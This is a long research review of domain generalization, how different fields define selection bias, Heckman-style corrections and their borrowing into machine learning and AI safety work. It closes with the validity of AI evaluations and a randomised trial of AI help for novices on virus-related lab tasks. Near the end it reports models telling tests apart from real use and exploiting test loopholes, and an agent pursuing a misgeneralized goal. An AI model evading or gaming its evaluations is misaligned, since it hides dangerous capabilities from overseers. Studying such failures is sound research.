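The causal model does better only if the non-causal link loses more than half its strength. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) derive a general condition of this kind, which requires non-causal correlations to reverse or become much weaker in the new setting. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* concludes that many popular benchmarks contain no such shift, which would explain why ordinary training often performs better on them.

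This explanation has the most support, but even if it is right, invariant methods may still not help much when the shift is strong. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested IRM on a version of Colored MNIST, where the shift is built in. With 500 training images, accuracy in the new setting was 72.0% for IRM, 69.0% for ordinary training and 82.0% for a model that saw only grey images. With 2,000 images, the figures were 91.0%, 90.0% and 93.0%.

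### Were the causal features really the stable ones?

Machlanski and colleagues also re-examined the three of Nastl and Hardt's datasets where causal features had done worst. Many of the features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income data, had the least stable relation to the outcome, while the relation for many non-causal features barely changed. Either the labels were wrong or something unmeasured was interfering.

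Nastl and Hardt had partly tested the first possibility. They removed causal features one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost none of these feature sets beat the full set. The exceptions all came from one task, predicting whether students answer questions correctly. Removing the skill being tested raised accuracy in the new setting there, even though that skill is plainly a cause. These checks make a single mislabelled feature an unlikely explanation, but they cannot detect a cause that nobody recorded.

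Reddy and colleagues argue that such unrecorded causes explain the results. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. The relation between income and food stamps then differs between states. A non-causal feature that reflects those policies can improve predictions by serving as a proxy for them. In simulations with a known hidden confounder, adding such features reduced the error.

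Their evidence from real data is weaker. They infer hidden confounding because P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x) all differ between settings in eight datasets, but different eligibility rules for food stamps could produce the same pattern without any confounder. Their figures for P(y|x) also cannot be right. They measure each change by how much information the setting gives about the variable. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is at most 1 bit, yet seven of the eight figures are close to 2. For hospital readmission, the figures for P(x), P(y) and P(x|y) imply a value of about 0.08.

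### Average accuracy and the worst case

According to the theory, causal or invariant predictors should perform well in the worst case, but most benchmarks report average performance. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training settings are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of cases where this pattern reverses. They found groups, sometimes making up more than half of the test set, in which models with higher accuracy in the training settings had lower accuracy.

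A search for such groups will tend to find some by chance, although chance is a less likely explanation for groups that are large and have recognisable content. The finding shows that averages can hide failures, but not that causal methods would avoid them. Two earlier results suggest that causal methods sometimes do. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports that a method based on causal structure was competitive on average and beat every rival in the worst setting. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues predicted the activity of genes after experimenters altered other genes. When the altered gene was not a cause of the target, using a stable subset of inputs led to less severe errors than pooling all the data. However, a forecast that ignored the inputs also did comparatively well.

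### Large pretrained models

Most recent image models start from networks pretrained on enormous collections of pictures, so a "new" setting in a benchmark may not be new to the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warned that pretrained networks could leak information about the test setting, and *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* asks whether recent gains come from better methods or only from stronger pretraining.

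Pretraining did not stop models from relying on misleading correlations, at least in the models of mid-2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large models on questions about images where such a correlation points to the wrong answer, and the best model scored 37.9%. The test measures how much the models relied on these correlations, but does not compare training methods for reducing that reliance.

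### A benchmark that could decide

Nastl and Hardt think it is up to supporters of causal methods to provide real datasets where these methods succeed. They suggest using hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. In such records, patients with asthma can appear to be at lower risk because doctors treat them more intensively. Outside hospital, that correlation should reverse, which is the kind of shift the theory requires.

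To separate these explanations, a better benchmark would need many real settings, ranging from mild shifts to reversals, with the strength of each shift measured independently of any method's performance. Experiments rather than expert judgement would establish which features are causes, and some settings would record the variables that are usually missing. Researchers would tune every method without using data from the test settings, and report results for the worst setting as well as the average. If the shifts in current benchmarks are too mild, causal predictors should overtake the others as the shifts get stronger. If hidden variables are the problem, causal predictors should improve once those variables are recorded. If neither happens, the theory's conditions probably hold too rarely in practice for it to be a good basis for choosing a predictor.

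## What different fields mean by selection bias

Some of the disagreement between fields is only about terminology. Two researchers can agree on the facts of a study and on how to correct the bias, while one calls it selection bias and the other confounding. Sometimes, though, researchers use the same term but make different assumptions, and a reader who misses this may apply the wrong correction.

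The table gives common meanings, though usage also varies within each field. S is the selection indicator, Y is the outcome, and X is the treatment or, in machine learning, the inputs.

| Field | Selection bias | Confounding | Generalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Econometrics | S, or the choice of X, depends on unmeasured causes of Y | Often the same thing as selection bias, if people choose X for reasons that affect Y | From Y given X where S = 1 to Y given X for everyone |
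| Epidemiology | X and Y, or their causes, both affect S, and the analysis keeps only S = 1 | X and Y have a common cause | From the effect of X on Y where S = 1 to the effect in a wider population |
| Missing-data statistics | S depends on Y even after accounting for X | X is related to the potential outcomes Y₁ and Y₀, one of which is always missing | From the recorded Y to the missing Y where S = 0 |
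| Research design | Groups with different X already differed, or people with S = 1 respond unusually to X | Groups with different X already differed in ways that affect Y | The effect of X on Y holds for other people, settings, treatments and measures |
| Machine learning | Often, S depends on X alone, so P(x) changes and P(y\|x) does not | Something unmeasured affects both X and Y | A model predicts Y from X accurately in new cases |

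### Choosing a treatment and entering the data

Suppose an agency offers a training course to 1,000 unemployed people and later records who has a job. Half have good prospects, and 80% of these find work with or without the course. Of the other half, 40% find work either way. If 400 people with good prospects enrol but only 100 of the others do, 72% of those who enrolled find work, compared with 48% of the rest, even though the course has no effect.

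Many economists would call this selection bias, because people selected themselves into the course. Epidemiologists would call it confounding, because a person's prospects affect both enrolment and employment. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) noted that econometricians sometimes use "selection bias" for what epidemiologists call "confounding by indication". Under either name, the remedy is to compare people with similar prospects.

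The economists' usage is reasonable because enrolment acts as the selection indicator for Y₁, the outcome with the course, and similar equations describe both problems.

The double meaning causes confusion when someone says that randomisation removes selection bias. It does remove self-selection into treatment, but people can still drop out afterwards. Hernán and colleagues describe an HIV study in which treatment side effects and a weak immune system both make patients more likely to leave. Suppose each arm of a trial has 500 severely ill patients and 500 others, and the drug has no effect. In both arms, 40% of the severely ill and 10% of the others develop AIDS, or 25% overall. If 100 severely ill patients drop out of the untreated arm, and 300 severely ill patients and 100 others drop out of the treated arm, then 20% of the remaining treated patients and 23% of the remaining untreated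 patients develop AIDS, so the drug appears to help.

How the bias arises can also affect the choice of method. If the researchers recorded the symptoms that lead patients to drop out, they can compare patients with the same symptoms, or weight each patient who stayed by the inverse of their probability of staying. But if the drug changes the symptoms, comparing patients with the same symptoms creates a new bias. Weighting still works, provided the researchers measured everything that affects both dropping out and the outcome.

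### A narrower definition and its revisions

Epidemiologists had long used "selection bias" for many problems. Hernán and colleagues proposed reserving the term for bias from conditioning on a common effect of two variables, one of which is the treatment or a cause of the treatment, and the other the outcome or a cause of the outcome. "Confounding" would then refer to bias from common causes of the treatment and the outcome.

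Some familiar categories, such as "healthy worker bias", include both selection bias and confounding. A study of a factory chemical has selection bias if it includes only people who are still at work, and both the chemical and poor health can make people leave. If researchers instead compare factory workers with the general public, the result is confounding, because health affects both who gets a factory job and who dies.

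The definition also excludes a problem that many people would call selection bias. In the earlier trial of a treatment for test scores, the average effect was lower than it would be in the region because most participants were young. If people volunteered before randomisation, the treatment could not affect who took part, and Hernán and colleagues say that volunteer bias cannot occur in such a trial. Campbell and Stanley would have called this problem a threat to external validity.

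A reading list from the Society for Epidemiologic Research (2017) pointed out that not all epidemiologists accepted such a sharp distinction. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, also uses the term "selection bias" when selection is associated with something that changes the size of the effect, as age does in the trial.

Hernán later extended the definition too. His 2017 commentary, *Selection Bias Without Colliders*, explains that conditioning on a variable that affects the outcome but is unrelated to the treatment can also cause selection bias when the treatment has an effect. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland gave an example of this in 1977.

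Suppose a chemical raises the risk of a disease from 10% to 20% in healthy people and from 40% to 50% in frail people, and half the population is frail. The overall risk rises from 25% to 35%, a ratio of 1.4. Now suppose four fifths of the frail people leave the study, whether or not they were exposed. Among those who remain, the risk rises from 15% to 25%, a ratio of 1.67. Exposure did not affect who left, so leaving was not a common effect of exposure and disease, but the ratio is still wrong for the full population. The difference in risk is 10 percentage points in both groups, so whether the study is biased depends on which measure the researcher reports.

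Kenah (2020), in *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias*, gave a definition that covers both this case and the common-effect cases. A study is free of selection bias if, among people with the same exposure and measured characteristics, taking part is unrelated to the outcome they would have under that exposure. An alternative condition for case-control studies is that taking part is unrelated to exposure among people with the same outcome and measured characteristics. This is enough to recover odds ratios, but not risks.

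Kenah also requires the measured characteristics to be sufficient to remove confounding. Read literally, this means the training course example has selection bias if nobody measured people's prospects, even though nobody is missing from the data. This requirement brings the definition closer to the economists' usage. Kenah gives a separate definition without it for studies that only describe associations.

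In 2022, Haidong Lu and colleagues split selection bias into two types, which correspond to failures of internal and external validity. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* (Mathur and Shpitser, 2024) modifies this split for cases where the treatment changes who is in the sample. Its example is a programme that gives employees more control over their work. The programme may reduce sick leave but also persuade more people to stay in their jobs.

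Suppose the programme reduces everyone's sick leave by 2 days a year. Without it, the company has 40 healthy employees who take 5 days each and 10 with chronic illnesses who take 20, for an average of 8. With it, 30 more people with chronic illnesses stay, and the average rises to 10.5. Mathur and Shpitser call this increase of 2.5 days the net treatment difference. A company planning for absences could find it useful, but the programme's effect on each employee is −2 days. Mathur and Shpitser distinguish a study's error in estimating the net treatment difference from the gap between that difference and the causal effect in the general population.

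Epidemiologists also disagree about whether selection bias requires anyone to be left out of the analysis. Hernán and colleagues use the term even when researchers merely adjust for a common effect. *Selection Bias Requires Selection* (Lu, Gonsalves and Westreich, 2024) distinguishes such adjustment from restricting the data to people with a particular value of the common effect.

### Selection on inputs or on outcomes

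Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, repeat Bianca Zadrozny's classification, in which selection can depend on neither x nor y, on x alone, on y alone, or on both. They study selection on x alone because they consider it the most important case in practice. Such selection creates the same mismatch as covariate shift, but they distinguish the two by the target population. In sample selection bias, the target population includes the kinds of patients in the study along with others, whereas in covariate shift it may be a different population altogether.

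Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias*, focus on selection on y. They trained a model on 679 lung nodules (357 malignant, 322 benign), and it classified about 75% of each kind correctly. If only 1 nodule in 100 were malignant where doctors use the model, it would still flag about a quarter of the benign nodules, and only about 3% of the nodules it flagged would be malignant.

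Both papers call their problem "sample selection bias". But P(y|x) stays the same in the case that Chauhan and colleagues study, while it changes in the nodule example, as it does in the earlier spam-filtering example. Weighting cases by x alone would therefore be right only for the first problem.

### Generalizability and transportability

Some researchers use "generalizability" when the target population includes the people in the study and "transportability" when it does not. Others treat the words as synonyms. Bareinboim's dissertation on generalizability, for instance, also covers transport to other populations.

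The distinction can affect the result even when the study and the target population are in the same town. Suppose a town has 100 young and 100 old people, and a trial enrols 50 of the young and 10 of the old. The treatment adds 2 points for young people and 10 for old people. The average effect is 6 points for the whole town but 7.1 points for the 140 people who were not in the trial.

To estimate the effect for the whole town, the researcher weights each participant by one over their probability of being in the trial, so the young get a weight of 2 and the old get 10. To estimate it for only the people outside the trial, the researcher weights each participant by their odds of being outside it, which are 1 for the young and 9 for the old. Because the weights depend on the target population, a paper that generalizes a result needs to specify that population.

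### When the definition changes the correction

Sugiyama and colleagues list several fields where covariate shift is "conceivable", and for econometrics they cite Heckman's 1979 article.

In Heckman's model, the average log wage in the sample contains the extra term σλ, so P(y|x) generally differs between the sample and the population. Covariate shift is the special case where σ = 0, so Heckman's correction is unnecessary.

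The citation does not affect the mathematics of Sugiyama and colleagues, and covariate shift can occur in economic data. But a reader may wrongly conclude that importance weights solve Heckman's problem. Sugiyama and colleagues estimate the weights without using any training outcomes, which they call irrelevant at that step. The outcomes are irrelevant there under covariate shift, but not in Heckman's model.

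The experiments in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, an earlier version of the work by Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, could not have revealed this problem because the researchers chose test cases with a probability that depended on a single input, which guaranteed covariate shift. There, their weights reduced the average error by about 6% compared with no weighting.

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025; since revised) includes covariate shift in its formal definitions of selection bias. The survey first describes selection bias broadly, as a selection process that makes the training data unrepresentative. But its formal definition of "individual selection bias" requires P(x) to differ between the training data and the target while P(y|x) stays the same. The survey describes this definition as similar to Shimodaira's, which was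 for covariate shift. Its definition of "group selection bias", where the proportions of known groups change, also keeps P(y|x) fixed.

Suppose a bank employee trusts this definition. The bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan, but it has repayment records only for past borrowers. Loan officers chose these borrowers partly on unrecorded impressions from interviews. Half the applicants have low incomes.

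| Applicants | Share who got a loan | Borrowers who repaid | All applicants who would repay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low income | 20% | 90% | 60% |
| High income | 80% | 95% | 92% |

The employee sees that borrowers have higher incomes than applicants, calls this selection bias, and gives each low-income borrower four times the weight of a high-income one. This lowers the estimated repayment rate for all applicants from 94% to 92.5%, but the true rate is 76%. The model still predicts a 90% repayment rate for low-income applicants, whose true rate is 60%.

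Weighted cross-validation would not reveal the error, because it tests the model only on borrowers. The employee would also see no reason to look for a variable that affects approval but not repayment, or to report a range. The most useful step would be to lend to a random sample of applicants the bank would normally reject, but the definition gives the employee no reason to do so.

The survey's formula for importance weights is more general than its definition. Each case's weight is the probability of its x and y together in the target population, divided by the same probability in the training data. These weights would correct the bank's estimate, but computing them requires knowing how many rejected applicants would have repaid. If P(y|x) were the same in both populations, it would cancel and the employee would need only incomes, but that assumption is false here.

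Liu, Tang and colleagues state the assumption and have separate categories for spurious correlations and for changes in P(y). A reader who compares the definition with how the bank chose its borrowers would notice the mismatch.

Chauhan and colleagues also mention Heckman's method and describe it as limited to linear regression, though Howe has since used it with neural networks. For someone choosing a correction, it matters more that the method corrects for selection on unobservables.

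### Should everyone use the same terms?

Hernán and colleagues wanted researchers to recognise that common causes and common effects create bias in different ways, but said they did not want to dictate what each bias is called. They also gave an example where the distinction makes no difference to the analysis.

Researchers study only firefighters to learn whether physical activity prevents heart disease. People who enjoy physical activity are more likely to become firefighters. Family background, here the parents' social and economic position, also affects who becomes a firefighter and, through childhood diet, who gets heart disease. Among firefighters, activity and family background are therefore associated even if they are unrelated in the general population. This is selection bias by the 2004 definition, but the remedy is to compare firefighters from similar backgrounds, as researchers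 would if background were a confounder, and many epidemiologists call it a confounder.

Arguably, each field's usage suits its own problems. Economists study choices, such as whether to take a job or join a training programme. Machine learning researchers often have plenty of inputs from the target population but no outcomes, so covariate shift is the kind of selection they have the data to correct. Epidemiologists often recruit their own participants and benefit from definitions that show them what to record, such as the family backgrounds of firefighters.

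This argument works well when people stay within their own field but is much weaker when they borrow methods from another. A single vocabulary still seems unlikely. Even within epidemiology, *The evolution of selection bias in the recent epidemiologic literature* (Lu, Howe and colleagues, 2025) describes the concept as continually evolving.

It is more practical for authors to state what selection depends on in their sample and for their purpose. An author who relies on covariate shift can write P(S=1|x, y) = P(S=1|x), which means the same thing in every field. The bank employee would then have had to ask whether loan officers were more likely to approve applicants who would repay than applicants with the same income who would not.

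## What machine learning and AI safety research took from the older work

Machine learning researchers took the term "sample selection bias" from economists, and many now use it for a problem that Heckman's method was not designed to solve.

An earlier field anticipated a result if it solved the same problem first, but it influenced later researchers only if they used its solution. Survey statisticians anticipated Shimodaira's weights for covariate shift. They probably also influenced Shimodaira, who pointed out the connection with their methods.

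### Heckman's correction and a charity's mailing list

Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, borrowed directly from Heckman. They studied decisions such as which people a charity should write to. A letter is worth sending if the person's chance of giving, times the likely gift, exceeds its cost. But the charity knows the size of the gift only for people who gave. In the paper's data, from a 1998 data mining contest, people who were less likely to give tended to give more when they did.

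Suppose a charity spends 70 cents on each letter, and some people respond to 5% of letters, giving $20 each time. A letter to one of them brings in $1 on average. A model trained on past donors, most of whom give often and give little, might predict a gift of only $12. The charity would then expect the letter to bring in 60 cents, less than it costs, and would wrongly leave these people out.

Zadrozny and Elkan adapted Heckman's two steps. They used the whole mailing list to estimate each person's chance of giving, with standard machine learning classifiers instead of a probit. They then added this estimate as an input to a model of gift size fitted only to donors. The added input replaces λ, which also depends only on the chance of selection.

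### How the name came apart from the model

Zadrozny's *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (2004) took the problem's name from econometrics. The paper describes Heckman's key insight as using an estimate of each case's chance of selection to correct the model. This leaves out the unmeasured factor that affects both selection and the outcome, which is what made Heckman's problem hard. The description would fit Horvitz and Thompson's weights equally well.

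Zadrozny lists four kinds of selection, and economists usually assume the one in which selection depends on both x and y. Zadrozny considers learning hopeless in that case unless the analyst has extra variables that account for selection and are recorded for the unselected cases too. Zadrozny then sets the case aside, arguing that economists want the true parameters of a model while a classifier only has to predict well. After that, Zadrozny uses "sample selection bias" to mean selection on x alone.

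That argument is weak, because good predictions for a population require its P(y|x), which selection on y distorts. The bank in the previous section wanted only predictions, and its model was still badly wrong about low-income applicants. Zadrozny argues more convincingly that analysts can bring a problem closer to the case where selection depends only on x by adding to x whatever affected selection, such as the facts doctors use to decide who gets a treatment. Even where this fails, that assumption is more realistic than treating the sample as random.

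In 2004, Zadrozny returned to the charity data for an example but kept only the people who had given. Excluding non-donors from the population removed the 2001 problem of not knowing what they would have given. Each sample selected 30% of donors from the four lower income levels and 90% from the four upper ones. Over 1,000 samples, the uncorrected averages were consistently too high, while the weighted ones had a mean of 15.62, matching the average gift among all donors.

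Zadrozny also divides learning methods into two kinds. With enough data, "local" methods depend only on P(y|x), so selection on x does not affect them. "Global" methods also depend on P(x). Zadrozny tested this on census data, making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set. For logistic regression, which Zadrozny calls local, the harm from selection shrank as the sample grew. Naive Bayes, a global method that treats the inputs as independent within each class, made more errors as the biased sample grew. Zadrozny added that correcting the evaluation matters more than correcting the training, because the average error rate depends on the mix of cases for every method.

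Logistic regression is local only if the model has the right form. The statistician Shimodaira had shown in 2000, four years before Zadrozny's machine learning analysis, that the best fit of a misspecified model depends on P(x). Shimodaira's article anticipated part of that analysis but apparently did not influence it, since Zadrozny's reference list does not include the article.

### Reweighting becomes the standard correction

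*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) calls Heckman's work pioneering and notes that machine learning papers on the subject mainly reweight the training cases. Its general formula gives each case a weight of P(S=1)/P(S=1|x, y), which would correct even for selection on the outcome y. The paper then concentrates on estimating the weights when selection does not depend on y.

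They examine two methods. One groups similar cases and counts the share of each group that entered the sample. The other, kernel mean matching, chooses weights that make the sample's average features match the population's. Both give imperfect weights, so Cortes and colleagues worked out how much harm the imperfections can do:

|R(h) − R(h′)| ≤ β × d(w, w′)

Here h is the prediction rule that a method learns with perfect weights w, and h′ is the rule it learns with estimated weights w′. R is the average loss in the population, d is the distance between the two sets of weights, and β is the method's sensitivity to changes in the weights. If β is 0.5 and the weights are 0.1 apart, the two rules' average losses differ by at most 0.05. For a large family of methods, Cortes and colleagues prove an upper limit on β that gets smaller as the analyst penalises complicated rules more heavily.

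Collecting more cases without outcomes improves the estimated weights and so tightens this bound, but it doesn't correct for selection that depends on y. The bank knows exactly what share of low-income applicants got loans, so it estimates P(S=1|x) without error, but its reweighted model still mispredicts how many of those applicants would repay.

Later work kept the term "sample selection bias" but not Heckman's model. *Improved Transferability of Data‐Driven Damage Models Through Sample Selection Bias Correction* (2020), a study of damage from natural disasters, follows Zadrozny's account of the problem and adapts the techniques of Cortes and colleagues. One of its examples is predicting the damage from an extreme typhoon using records of moderate ones. The paper mentions Heckman's correction but says the method applies only to linear regression.

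Zadrozny had said the same in 2004. The claim was true of the original two-step method, but economists already had selection models for other outcomes. In 1981 Wynand van de Ven and Bernard van Praag published one for yes-or-no outcomes, which many classifiers predict.

### Heckman-type models return

A few machine learning researchers have since returned to selection on unobservables. Mai, Du and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias*, note that few methods handle labels that are missing for reasons connected with the labels themselves. They explain that the two-step method does not carry over to classifiers, because in a nonlinear model the term that corrects for selection is no longer a multiple of λ.

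They start instead from a method by the econometrician William Greene, which estimates selection and outcome together. An unmeasured factor ε affects both, and once ε is fixed the two are independent:

P(y, S=1 | x, z) = average over ε of P(y|x, ε) × P(S=1|z, ε)

A computer approximates the average by drawing many random values of ε. In Greene's method, cases with missing labels affect the outcome equation only through the estimates of how selection works. Mai and colleagues therefore give each of these cases a provisional label and an estimated chance of selection. They report that this outperforms existing methods on real datasets. But the provisional labels come from a classifier trained on the selected cases, so they may bring back some of the bias where selection is strong.

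The exclusion restriction is as hard to find in machine learning as in economics. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (Mai and Wu, 2023) tries to choose it automatically. With 20 variables that affect selection, an analyst could pick more than a million sets for the outcome equation. The algorithm searches for sets that give accurate predictions on the selected cases. It also checks whether the implied correlation between the two errors falls within a range that the analyst considers plausible.

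Good fit cannot establish an exclusion restriction, as the earlier example of young children and women's wages showed. The plausible range for the correlation can help rule out some choices, but the analyst has to get that range from outside the data.

Kahng, Do and Zhong (2023), in *Domain Generalization via Heckman-Type Selection Models*, apply Heckman's idea to prediction in new settings. They treat each setting as a non-random sample from one common population, with selection that depends on both the inputs and the outcome. Unlike the invariance methods, their method models how cases enter each setting and aims to predict well across the whole population. They prove that it can outperform ordinary training under certain conditions. The method is better suited to hospitals that differ in which patients they admit than to hospitals that treat the same patients differently, because differences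 in treatment are not a matter of selection.

### The 2016 safety agenda

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out five research problems about accidents with AI systems, including distributional shift. In their running example, a cleaning robot has learned on factory floors to use harsh materials that would do damage in an office. They want a system that usually performs well in a new setting and can detect when it is performing badly.

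"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes importance weighting but objects that the covariate shift assumption is strong and untestable, so a system that relies on it could fail without anybody noticing. Critics of ignorability had long made the same objection to that assumption.

Amodei and colleagues see more promise in partially specified models, which make assumptions about some aspects of the data and leave the rest open. Their example is a linear regression, y = wx + v, in which the unmeasured part v averages zero at every value of x. That is enough to estimate w, and the same w remains the best choice if P(x) changes. They connect this idea with the generalized method of moments, which estimates parameters from conditions on averages, and with instrumental variables. Both are tools from econometrics, the field they credit with "most of the historical development".

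In a selected sample, however, v often does not average zero at every x. Among the working women in Heckman's data it averages σλ. The agenda therefore borrows economists' methods for dealing with errors of unknown shape but not their models of how people enter the data. The list of 170 references shows the same pattern:

| Topic in the agenda | Earlier work it cites | Related work it does not cite |
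| --- | --- | --- |
| Reweighting | Shimodaira, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* | Heckman, Zadrozny, Cortes and colleagues |
| Partially specified models | Lars Hansen, Denis Sargan, Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin | Manski |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Jerzy Neyman, Donald Rubin, Pearl | Pearl's work with Bareinboim |
| Training on several settings | A speech recognition system that one of the authors worked on | Campbell, Peters and colleagues on invariant prediction |

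The Rubin who appears beside Anderson is the econometric theorist Herman Rubin. The agenda cites Donald Rubin's 1974 article on causal effects but not his 1976 article on missing data.

The agenda's references for the generalized method of moments include, apparently by mistake, "Networks and economic life", a chapter by Walter Powell and Laurel Smith-Doerr in a handbook of economic sociology. The authors may have meant the econometrician James Powell, who wrote about partially specified models and whose estimators for selected samples appear earlier in this history.

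Two of the omissions are directly relevant to the agenda's goals. One goal is for models to estimate, or at least bound, their performance on new distributions, and Manski had worked on bounds of this kind since the late 1980s. Suppose a system is right in 95% of the cases that resemble its training data, and 20% of the cases in a new setting are of a kind nobody has checked. If the system is still right in 95% of the familiar cases, its overall accuracy must be between 76% and 96%.

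The agenda also describes distributional shift as a type of counterfactual and cites an overview by Pearl. *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012), which appeared at a conference on AI and statistics four years before the agenda, gives the exact condition under which a researcher can recover an odds ratio from a selected sample.

### Later safety papers

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues, tests agents in small grid-like environments. It cites the same 2009 book, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, on distributional shift. In its test for this problem, the agent must get past lava that moves slightly between training and use. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which shares two authors with the 2016 agenda, puts more emphasis on adversaries and on rare, extreme events. Importance weights help little with such events because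 the training data contain few or no examples to weight.

In 2022 two papers, one led by Lauro Langosco and the other by Rohin Shah, described goal misgeneralization, in which an agent's abilities carry over to new situations but its intended goal does not. In the best-known example, researchers trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles skilfully.

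### Reinvention, inheritance or a new problem?

The 2016 agenda consists mostly of questions, and where it describes a solution, it usually names the statisticians or economists behind it. It therefore gives little support to the claim that safety researchers reinvented old ideas.

Machine learning took weighting for covariate shift from statistics, and the safety agenda took it from machine learning, along with the objection that nobody can test the assumption behind it. The agenda cites Shimodaira and the 2009 book directly, so it did not depend on the papers that had borrowed Heckman's term. It did not take up selection on unobservables, although safety researchers have uses for that idea.

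Suppose 5% of an AI system's answers are harmful, and its developers rely on users' ratings to find them. Users rate 10% of the good answers but only 2% of the harmful ones, because harmful advice can look plausible. Of every 1,000 answers, users rate 95 of the good ones and 1 of the harmful ones, so the developers conclude that about 1% are harmful. If users behave this way on every topic, reweighting the ratings by topic will not correct the estimate.

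Reference lists are limited evidence of influence. Amodei and colleagues say that a full review of the relevant work would need its own paper, so a missing name may reflect only a lack of space. Researchers also learn ideas from textbooks and teaching. Zadrozny, like Cortes and colleagues, cites a textbook by Roderick Little and Donald Rubin for missing data instead of Rubin's original article. A citation doesn't prove influence either, since Cortes and colleagues credit Heckman without using his model.

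The equations are better evidence of borrowing. A paper that adopted Heckman's model would normally include an unmeasured factor that affects both selection and outcome, and need a variable that affects only selection. The models of 2023 include such a factor, but the reweighting papers of 2004 and 2008 do not. A handful of papers cannot represent a whole field. Richens and Everitt, for instance, later made causal models central to their account of robust agents.

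Goal misgeneralization is partly an old problem, which Pearl and Bareinboim would call a failure of identification. When an agent was trained on game levels that always had the coin at the end, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" earned the same rewards, so the training data could not determine which goal it would learn. Adding levels with the coin in other places would have helped, whereas adding more levels of the same kind or reweighting the existing ones would not.

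A wage equation that does not carry over to a new population gives wrong predictions, and an economist can discard it. An agent with the wrong goal, however, uses its skills to pursue that goal, and its actions affect which situations it meets next. The older methods mostly assume that the analyst has already chosen the outcome to predict or the effect to estimate, and they were not designed for a system that may have learned to pursue a different outcome.

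## External validity in the testing of AI systems

Developers and governments test AI systems to predict how the systems will behave once people use them. Several papers from 2026 judge these tests by the standards of research design, using the terms that Campbell introduced for experiments on people.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

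### Randomised trials of AI assistance

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks, can show that a model answers biology questions well, but not whether novices do better in a laboratory with the model's help. A randomised trial can estimate that causal effect.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such trials. It adopts the four types of validity from Shadish, Cook and Campbell and adds a fifth principle, that outsiders should be able to see, check and repeat what the researchers did. Many of the threats it lists are old ones, such as dropout and discouraged control groups. Others are new or take a new form with AI:

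| Threat | Type of validity | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version drift | Internal | A company updates the model partway through the study |
| Contamination | Internal | People in the control group start using an AI tool on their own |
| Spillover | Internal | A treated employee shares AI-written templates with untreated colleagues |
| Changed construct | Construct | With AI help, a programming test no longer measures syntax, logic and debugging as separate skills |
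| Version generalisability | External | A result for one model does not hold for its successor |

Suppose a model adds 2 points to people's scores before an update and 8 points after it. A trial with half its sessions on each side of the update finds an average gain of 5 points, which is wrong for both versions. Researchers can prevent this by fixing one version for the whole trial, as the guidelines advise. If they fix the older version, they correctly find a gain of 2 points, but most people may have stopped using that version by the time the results come out. Campbell and Cronbach argued about this trade-off between internal and external validity.

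The guidelines treat all five principles as parallel, whereas Campbell put one kind of validity first. Under the guidelines, strength in one principle cannot make up for weakness in another. Researchers should state each finding for a named population, task, form of AI access, comparison and period, and say that any broader claim needs more evidence. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

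### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use leading AI models. Neither group received technical guidance from people.

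Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

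Other results point to a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI models than without them. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, but they designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

The closest thing to a clear effect was in growing cells, where 53 of 77 people with AI models succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 without them (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 51 of 64 and 40 of 64, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). However, attendance was determined after randomisation, so this comparison could suffer from selection bias.

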